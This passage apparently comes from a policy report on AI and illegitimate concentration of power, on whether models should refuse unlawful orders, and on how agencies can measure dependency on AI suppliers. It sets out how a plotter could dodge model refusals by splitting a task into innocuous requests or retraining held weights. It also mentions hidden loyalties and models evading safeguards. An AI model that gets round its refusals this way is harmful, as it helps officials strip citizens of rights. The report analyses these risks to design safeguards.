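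Several companies now sell frontier models, which makes it harder for one group to have the only good one. An opposition party, a newspaper and a court could each use AI to examine an interior minister's decree. But competition among suppliers does little to restrain a government that buys from all of them. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause allowing any lawful use of its models, other companies accepted it. A government can also take the newest model for itself and leave everyone else with older ones.

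Courts can declare an order unlawful, but they are slow. In Anthropic's dispute, even the first ruling suspending some of the government's measures took almost a month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which events after 1925 happen ten times as fast but institutions don't speed up. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to the Cuban missile crisis, and the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours, so a court that took a month to rule would have been too late.

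Courts also need people to carry out their rulings. If the minister's system does not carry out a judge's order to restore the deleted voters, the judge has to rely on officials who can override the system. Courts therefore provide less protection in the situation that the first two premises describe.

A federal system is a stronger obstacle, because a plotter has to deal with many separate authorities. American states run their own elections and employ their own police, and 22 of them won limits on the sharing of their residents' Medicaid data. Combining records weakens this protection by letting one federal office search information that a state official might have refused to send, but it does not give that office control of a state's polling stations. The argument that AI could make a coup easier is therefore stronger for a centralised country, where one ministry runs both the police and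 the voter roll, than for the United States.

### Whether people would resist a slow loss of influence

In gradual disempowerment, no soldier has to decide whether to shoot, so people might not know what to refuse. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they would resist anyway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the scenario includes forces that speed up the loss of influence but almost none that slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

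These examples give only partial support. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of power. They also think a government with advanced surveillance could predict unrest and stop it early. Both sides could be right at different times, since organised workers may win strong protections while employers still need them, and find it much harder to win anything later.

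Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. European countries protect workers more strongly, and the Chinese Communist Party controls more tightly how companies deploy AI. This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", but it is less reassuring about any one country. For example, the Communist Party could slow the replacement of workers and still use AI to make itself less dependent on the public.

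Resistance to AI might also help someone trying to seize power. Jedlička imagines people who depend on the AI industry facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or independence, and argues that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. If radicals sabotaged a power station, an interior minister plotting a takeover would have a much better excuse for emergency powers.

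### Which orders a model should refuse

If AI replaces people who might have refused to help with a coup, developers could train it to refuse as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems should decline such requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and instructs it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it does not settle what a military version would do.

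A rule that AI models must refuse unlawful orders is hard to apply because lawyers often disagree about what is lawful. Two American courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic after months of argument. A model asked to enforce those measures on the first day would have had no settled answer about whether they were lawful. A rule against postponing elections would also fail in some cases. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament lawfully extended its own term during the war.

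Soldiers in many countries have a narrower duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This is a better standard for a model because it leaves disputed questions to courts. It would cover orders to fire on peaceful protesters or invent votes, but probably not the minister's decree if a government lawyer had written a plausible justification.

A plotter could also avoid refusals by dividing the work into separate requests. "List residents whose documents have expired" is a normal request in an interior ministry, and so is "remove these entries from the roll". A clerk who received both in the week before an election might guess that the aim was to keep people from voting, but a model given each request separately would lack the context to connect them. A government that holds a model's weights could also try to train it not to refuse.

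It also matters who writes the rules the model follows. If Anthropic trains Claude to reject a minister's order, a private company has limited what an elected government can do. That could protect citizens from a minister who intends to cancel an election. But the same power would let a company's managers make their model refuse to help with an investigation of the company, or with a law that would break it up. If the government writes the rules instead, that minister may decide what counts as a coup.

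A legislature could avoid part of this dilemma by passing a law with a short public list of actions that no government AI system may carry out. The supplier would train the model to follow the list, and an independent body would test whether it did. When the model refused a request, it would send it to a judge or inspector outside the ministry, who could approve the request if the refusal was wrong. The supplier would then have less freedom to invent restrictions, and the minister could not remove them alone. A ruling party with a large majority could still change the law, but it would have to do so in public.

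The law would also have to specify who is responsible when a machine carries out an order. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that legal rules on delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions are still written for human officials. A clerk who unlawfully removes voters from the rolls can lose their job or go to prison, and fear of that is one reason to refuse. If an AI system removes the voters instead, nobody in the ministry will have that reason to refuse unless the law makes a named person responsible for what the system does.

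### How likely it is

No estimate of the probability has a good empirical basis, because there are no past cases to count. Powell and Thyne's figures average seven or eight coup attempts a year, but few took place in rich, established democracies, where several of the leading AI developers are based. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability even for the most extreme outcomes. They argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence.

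The estimated probability of a successful AI-enabled coup depends heavily on the assumptions. Such a coup requires that AI can replace most of the people a coup needs, that a small group controls this AI, that the group tries to seize power, and that nobody stops it. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the overall probability is 0.16%. At 60% it is 13%, and at 90% it is 66%. Informed people could defend very different figures for the first three conditions, so a precise overall estimate would mostly reflect the views of whoever made it.

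### Proposed safeguards

Some safeguards are worth having even if a seizure of power is unlikely. Davidson and his co-authors want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties and developers to share powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that no single group has them alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly proposes spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier models available to many parties.

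With wider access, more people could misuse a dangerous model. A compromise would be to give parliaments, courts and state governments the newest models at the same time as ministers, without releasing them to everyone. Those bodies would need their own experts to use the models.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose checks and balances among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers. They assume a liberal democracy that can already divide power. Their proposal could make a coup harder to start, but it would help little in a country where one party already controls the courts.

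The most direct safeguard is to keep people at the steps where a refusal would matter, such as arrests and changes to the voter roll. In the ministry example, requiring 50 people to know about the plan instead of ten would reduce the chance that nobody objects from 82% to about 36%. The ministry could still automate most of its letters. The 50 people would need enough time to understand what they were approving, and legal protection if they refused.

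## Ways to detect dependency and privacy loss in advance

Many institutions in these cases learned how exposed they were only after something went wrong. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude before asking its staff what depended on it. Services Australia learned of the breach in its portal from the company that had caused it. Methods for finding such problems earlier exist, and some have been used outside AI long enough to show how they fail.

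### Registers of suppliers

An institution can use a register of the outside companies behind each function, including those its main supplier relies on, to see which functions would stop if a particular company stopped. Indirect suppliers matter because the failure of one can disrupt several services at once, as when a Cloudflare failure hit both ChatGPT and Claude.

Europe's financial supervisors require banks to keep registers of their suppliers, and have used them to identify critical suppliers. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, fewer than 7% of the registers passed all 116 data quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so most errors were probably small. But even a small error can hide a shared supplier. If one bank enters a cloud company's name and another enters the name of the company's Irish subsidiary, a supervisor may count two suppliers instead of one.

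A register can also miss AI that is built into another product. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out the White House budget office's purchasing rules for federal agencies. The rules exempt common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor chooses to use without being asked. The Pentagon ran into this problem when it tried to find Claude in its contractors' products.

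A House bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would address part of the gap. Its sponsor says it would let civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what each agent can reach and shut any agent off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

### Replacement drills

In a replacement drill, staff switch off a service and time how long the substitute takes to work acceptably. A register cannot show this replacement time (*R*).

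Netflix, which runs its video service on AWS, has run a similar exercise, called Chaos Kong, for years. Its engineers simulate the loss of all AWS data centres in one region and move customers to another. When a fault hit AWS's Virginia data centres in September 2015, Netflix had, by its own account, only a brief interruption, and it credited the exercises. But the exercises only moved customers from one part of AWS to another, so they didn't show how long it would take Netflix to leave AWS.

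Trump's order to stop using Claude was an unplanned test of how much agencies depended on it. Unplanned tests are often more accurate than planned ones because managers can't schedule them for a quiet week or put their best engineers on standby. But switching a model off at once, as some civilian agencies did, is weak evidence that an agency can do without it unless the agency's work continues.

A drill for replacing an AI model also needs a quality standard, since a substitute can answer every request but make more mistakes. An agency could keep timing the switch until the new model decides at least 95% of 500 past cases correctly. If people are the fallback, the agency has to repeat the drill, because staff who could do the work last year may have since retired.

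### A dependency table for one agency

A hypothetical county agency pays benefits, hears appeals and protects children. It uses AI from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, for ten functions. Managers set the longest tolerable outage (*H*) for each function after talking to the people it serves. They use drills to determine *R*.

| Function | Supplier | *H* | *R* | *R* longer than *H*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
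| Drafting letters | Alder | 10 days | 3 days | No |
| Summarising case files | Alder | 15 days | 6 days | No |
| Answering questions on the website | Alder | 5 days | 2 days | No |
| Searching the benefit rules | Alder | 20 days | 1 day | No |
| Interpreting phone calls | Alder | 1 day | 5 days | Yes |
| Checking claims for fraud | Birch | 7 days | 45 days | Yes |
| Transcribing appeal hearings | Birch | 30 days | 10 days | No |
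| Forecasting the budget | Birch | 30 days | 12 days | No |
| Recalculating payments | Cedar | 2 days | 40 days | Yes |
| Sorting urgent reports about children | Cedar | 4 hours | 21 days | Yes |

The agency is dependent for four of the ten functions. *H* is a judgement, and a manager who wants to look well prepared may set it too high. Here, though, doubling or halving any single entry would leave the count at four, because each of the four replacement times is at least five times as long as the agency can wait, and each of the other six is less than half as long as it can wait.

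The agency also needs to know who controls each product:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Hosted general model | Open-weight model on the agency's machines | Hosted specialist product |
| Share of national market | 40% | 12% | 4% |
| Functions with dependency | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Who can change it | Alder, with 60 days' notice | The agency | Cedar, without notice |
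| Who can suspend it | Alder, or a government by order | The agency | Cedar, Cedar's own supplier, or a government by order |
| Who can inspect it | The agency can test it and read its logs | The agency, including the weights | Cedar; the agency sees only results |

If Cedar goes bankrupt on a Monday morning, reports about children in danger will pile up unsorted by the afternoon, and families will miss payments on Wednesday. Cedar could also demand a much higher price when its contract comes up for renewal. Yet a competition authority would have little reason to look at Cedar, because its market share adds only 16 points to the concentration index, compared with 1,600 for Alder.

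Birch has little of this power, even though the agency depends on its fraud checks, because the agency's copy of the model would keep running if Birch closed. The danger for the agency is a serious flaw that forces it to switch the model off.

Suppose a register of sub-suppliers then shows that Cedar's product runs on Alder's model. An outage at Alder would stop seven functions, but the drills measured them one at a time. If one team has to replace Alder's five functions in turn and starts with phone calls, the most urgent, it will finish the website on day 7 and the case summaries on day 16, both past their limits, although each passed its own drill. If the team leaves phone calls until last, the other four will be ready in time, but people who need an interpreter will wait 17 days instead of five.

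The agency can also use the table to find inexpensive repairs. A standing contract with human interpreters could cut the wait for phone calls to a few hours. For payments, the agency could raise *H* by sending everyone last week's amount and correcting it later, though that would probably not cover 40 days. Sorting reports about children is harder to fix, because the agency would need enough trained people on duty to take over within four hours.

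### Privacy assessments

A privacy impact assessment describes what personal data a system will hold, where the data come from, who will see them and what could go wrong. Since 2002, US law has required federal agencies to write one for many new systems. The assessments are most useful before a system starts, while officials can still change its design.

The Department of Homeland Security's expanded check of voters' citizenship shows how this can fail. The department wrote the assessment of its own system and published it about five months after launch. Officials had already warned of errors and legal problems by then, but their warnings did not stop the system.

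An assessment usually covers one system, but much of the privacy loss comes from combining several. A hospital file without names and a collection of forum posts might each pass, even if a language model could match patients to their posts. An agency could test for this by repeating Lermen and colleagues' re-identification experiment on a few hundred people in its own files. A low re-identification rate would apply only to that model and those datasets, so the agency would have to repeat the test when either changed.

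### Audits of searches

A query audit checks whether officials used personal data in the way an assessment describes, by comparing logged searches with the rules and the reasons staff gave.

The FBI's searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act are one of the best-documented examples. In one case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to satisfy the rules. The FBI then required staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its internal auditors found that 82% of the searches they sampled from before the changes followed the rules, compared with 96% of those from afterwards.

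This is good evidence that audits can improve ordinary behaviour. Still, at the later rate, about 4,000 of every 100,000 searches would break the rules. The improvement also came after the donors had lost some of their privacy. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Section 702 lapsed on June 12 but agencies expect to continue under existing approvals until March 2027, so audits are still needed.

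Random samples are poor at catching rare, deliberate abuse. If a share *v* of searches is improper and auditors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one improper search is

1 − (1 − *v*)*ⁿ*.

If one search in 1,000 is improper, auditors who check 3,000 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one improper search. But if an officer looks up ten political opponents among a million legitimate searches, checking 1,000 at random gives only about a 1% chance of finding any of those ten lookups. Auditors therefore also need to check suspicious searches, such as those that name a politician or give no case number.

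AI agents make it harder to decide what counts as a search. If an officer types one instruction and the agent then looks up 5,000 people, a log that records only the instruction would show one search. Auditors need a log of both the instruction and every record the agent opened.

### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal a pattern before it causes a disaster, especially if they include near misses. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have sent more than two million confidential safety reports to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common they are, because an increase may mean only that more people decided to report.

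Europe's rules for AI incidents are more specific. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed it. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within these limits:

| Result of the incident | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
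| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a five-day limit had applied in Australia, OpenAI would have had to send its notice more than three weeks earlier, but the limit would not have shortened the 54 days before the company recorded the breach. The categories also fit dependency badly. If a hospital's AI service fails for six hours and staff manage without it, nothing irreversible has happened, but the outage would be a useful warning.

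The United States has no equivalent federal system. A bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour and security breaches to the Department of Commerce. Another House bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the board's findings could not expose anyone to liability. That may make companies more willing to cooperate, but the board could not make them fix anything.

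### Exercises and forecasts

A scenario exercise can reveal several weaknesses at once, such as officials not knowing whom to call. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic in the UK. It found that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with one. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had not finished carrying out many of the recommendations, and its plans were designed for influenza, a different disease.

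Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend examining how one failure could spread through connected systems and preparing emergency plans. They also advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which would limit the personal data it could access. Their work is about people losing control of AI systems, so to test for dependency, their exercises would need another scenario in which the model works properly but the supplier withdraws it.

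The International Criminal Court is a more encouraging example because it acted on such a scenario before the United States sanctioned it as an institution. Earlier sanctions on its prosecutor had made that scenario hard to ignore.

A forecast is useful if it has a date and a probability, so that people can check it later. Suppose an agency estimates a 5% chance each year that a supplier will withdraw a service for longer than the agency can wait. Over a four-year contract, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The 5% is uncertain because frontier models have been withdrawn too few times to give a reliable rate. By running a drill, an agency can find out that it needs 40 days to replace a service, even if it doesn't know how likely it is to lose that service.

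### What federal purchasing rules require

The US budget office issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* explains that the memorandum on how agencies use AI creates a "high-impact" category for uses that could affect people's rights or safety, and requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for these uses. Vought's memorandum on purchasing comes closer than the other current rules to addressing dependency.

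Vought tells agencies to avoid expensive dependence on one supplier. Contracts must include terms that make it easier to leave a supplier, such as the right to move data and models. They must permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. They must also let the agency test the system regularly, for example every quarter, using data the supplier cannot see. Such tests are a good safeguard against a model that gets worse or that its maker has tuned to pass a known test.

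The memorandum does not require agencies to run a replacement drill, set a longest tolerable outage or measure how long replacement takes. Its instructions for ending a contract begin when the agency decides not to renew, but access can also end without warning, as it did in June 2026 when Anthropic's customers lost two models with no time to prepare. Agencies only have to "consider" requiring notice before a supplier adds new features. The invented county agency's contract with Cedar could meet all these terms and still leave the agency 38 days short on payments.

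The purchasing rules also exclude intelligence agencies and national security systems. President Trump covered these in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) quotes the memorandum's criticism of previous administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and the White House says the memorandum directs agencies to quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that suppliers need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify a system the military depends on.

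That ban makes it less likely that a supplier will suddenly suspend service, but it shifts leverage to the government. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A unit could therefore lose a supplier because its own government ended the agreement, so the unit would still need a tested replacement.

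### The Senate bill, the White House accord and the EU code

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on September 29, 2026, that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report on their security. It has not become law. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), suppliers would have to disclose who can access their model weights, any suspected sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model.

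This would give the Pentagon a much better view of its suppliers' security, but it would not show how long the Pentagon needs to replace a supplier. Suppliers would report incidents that affect a model's availability, which is useful, but *R* depends mostly on the customer's own staff and systems. Banks's concern is espionage. In a letter described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that a malicious employee could steal a model or create a hidden way into defence systems.

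The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways, but not customers that cannot replace a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common test method, so two companies could both pass audits whose results cannot be compared.

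The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories to record what they know about how their models fit into other systems, and to give these records to the AI Office on request. Regulators could use them to trace a product like Cedar's back to Alder. The code also requires outside evaluation of many models, but a company may go ahead without it if it looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

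| Test | US budget office memoranda | Senate bill | White House accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden suppliers | Agencies may favour bidders that name subcontractors | Suppliers report how they secure their supply chain | No | Records of how models fit into other systems |
| Replacement time | Terms that make leaving easier, but no drill | No | No | No |
| Privacy | Contract terms and early involvement of privacy officials | Reports of unauthorised access to data | No | A risk developers must consider |
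| Deadline for incidents | None in the purchasing rules | 72 hours or 7 days | None | 2 to 15 days |
| Concentration of power | Dependence on a supplier only | No | No | A risk developers must consider |

### Misuse, accidents and concentration of power

The Senate bill and the accord mainly cover misuse and accidents, such as a stolen model or one that attacks the wrong network. The purchasing memorandum also covers a supplier's economic power over an agency. None of them deals with a government office gaining more control over citizens by using a secure and reliable model as its maker intended.

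The EU code is a partial exception. It includes privacy and concentration of power among the risks that developers must consider when they list a model's dangers. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from the research group METR, copies this approach by including concentration of power among the risks to review. But the code specifies only four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could consider concentration of power, decide that its model poses no serious risk of that kind, and do no more about it.

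The code covers dependency even less well, because it deals with risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and an agency can become dependent on quite an ordinary model. But the code counts senior managers among possible insider threats, so its security measures should in principle make it harder for an executive to give a model a hidden loyalty. The Senate bill's reports on insiders could help in the same way, although the company would be reporting on its own leaders.

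An agency could measure part of this risk by counting how many people can stop a decision before and after it adopts AI. Suppose 40 caseworkers at the county agency once approved changes to payments, and now two administrators control the software that makes them. The number of people who could question an order to stop paying a critic of the county's leader would have fallen from 40 to two. The count would show this change before anyone gave such an order, though it would not reveal anyone's intentions. None of the four sets of rules requires agencies to do this count.

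### Who pays, and who is allowed to look

Reporting rules meant to control large suppliers can protect them from smaller competitors. If a set of reports costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02% of it on reporting, while a company with $20 million spends 10%. The smaller company may give up on government work, leaving the government with fewer suppliers to choose from.

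The Senate bill is meant to avoid this by covering only companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The EU code lets smaller developers ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These measures answer much of the objection, but any threshold based on size would exempt Cedar. A better rule would base the duty on how badly a customer needs the service, and have the customer measure replacement time. Cedar would then have to cooperate with a drill, which should cost it much less than a full reporting programme.

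Outside auditors may not be allowed to see AI systems used in defence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release, looking for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA has the clearances, but it also uses frontier models, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging whether intelligence agencies had become too powerful or too dependent on a supplier.

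Secrecy makes outside checks harder but not impossible. Cleared reviewers at the Justice Department found the FBI's search for campaign donors, and a secret court's opinion describing it became public about a year later. The Senate bill would require the defence secretary to tell two committees about each case of acute risk within seven days of a supplier's notice. Without revealing what any system does, the Pentagon could also publish totals such as how many functions use AI, how many would take longer to replace than the military can wait, and how many it has tested in the past year. A cleared inspector could check the secret table behind those totals.
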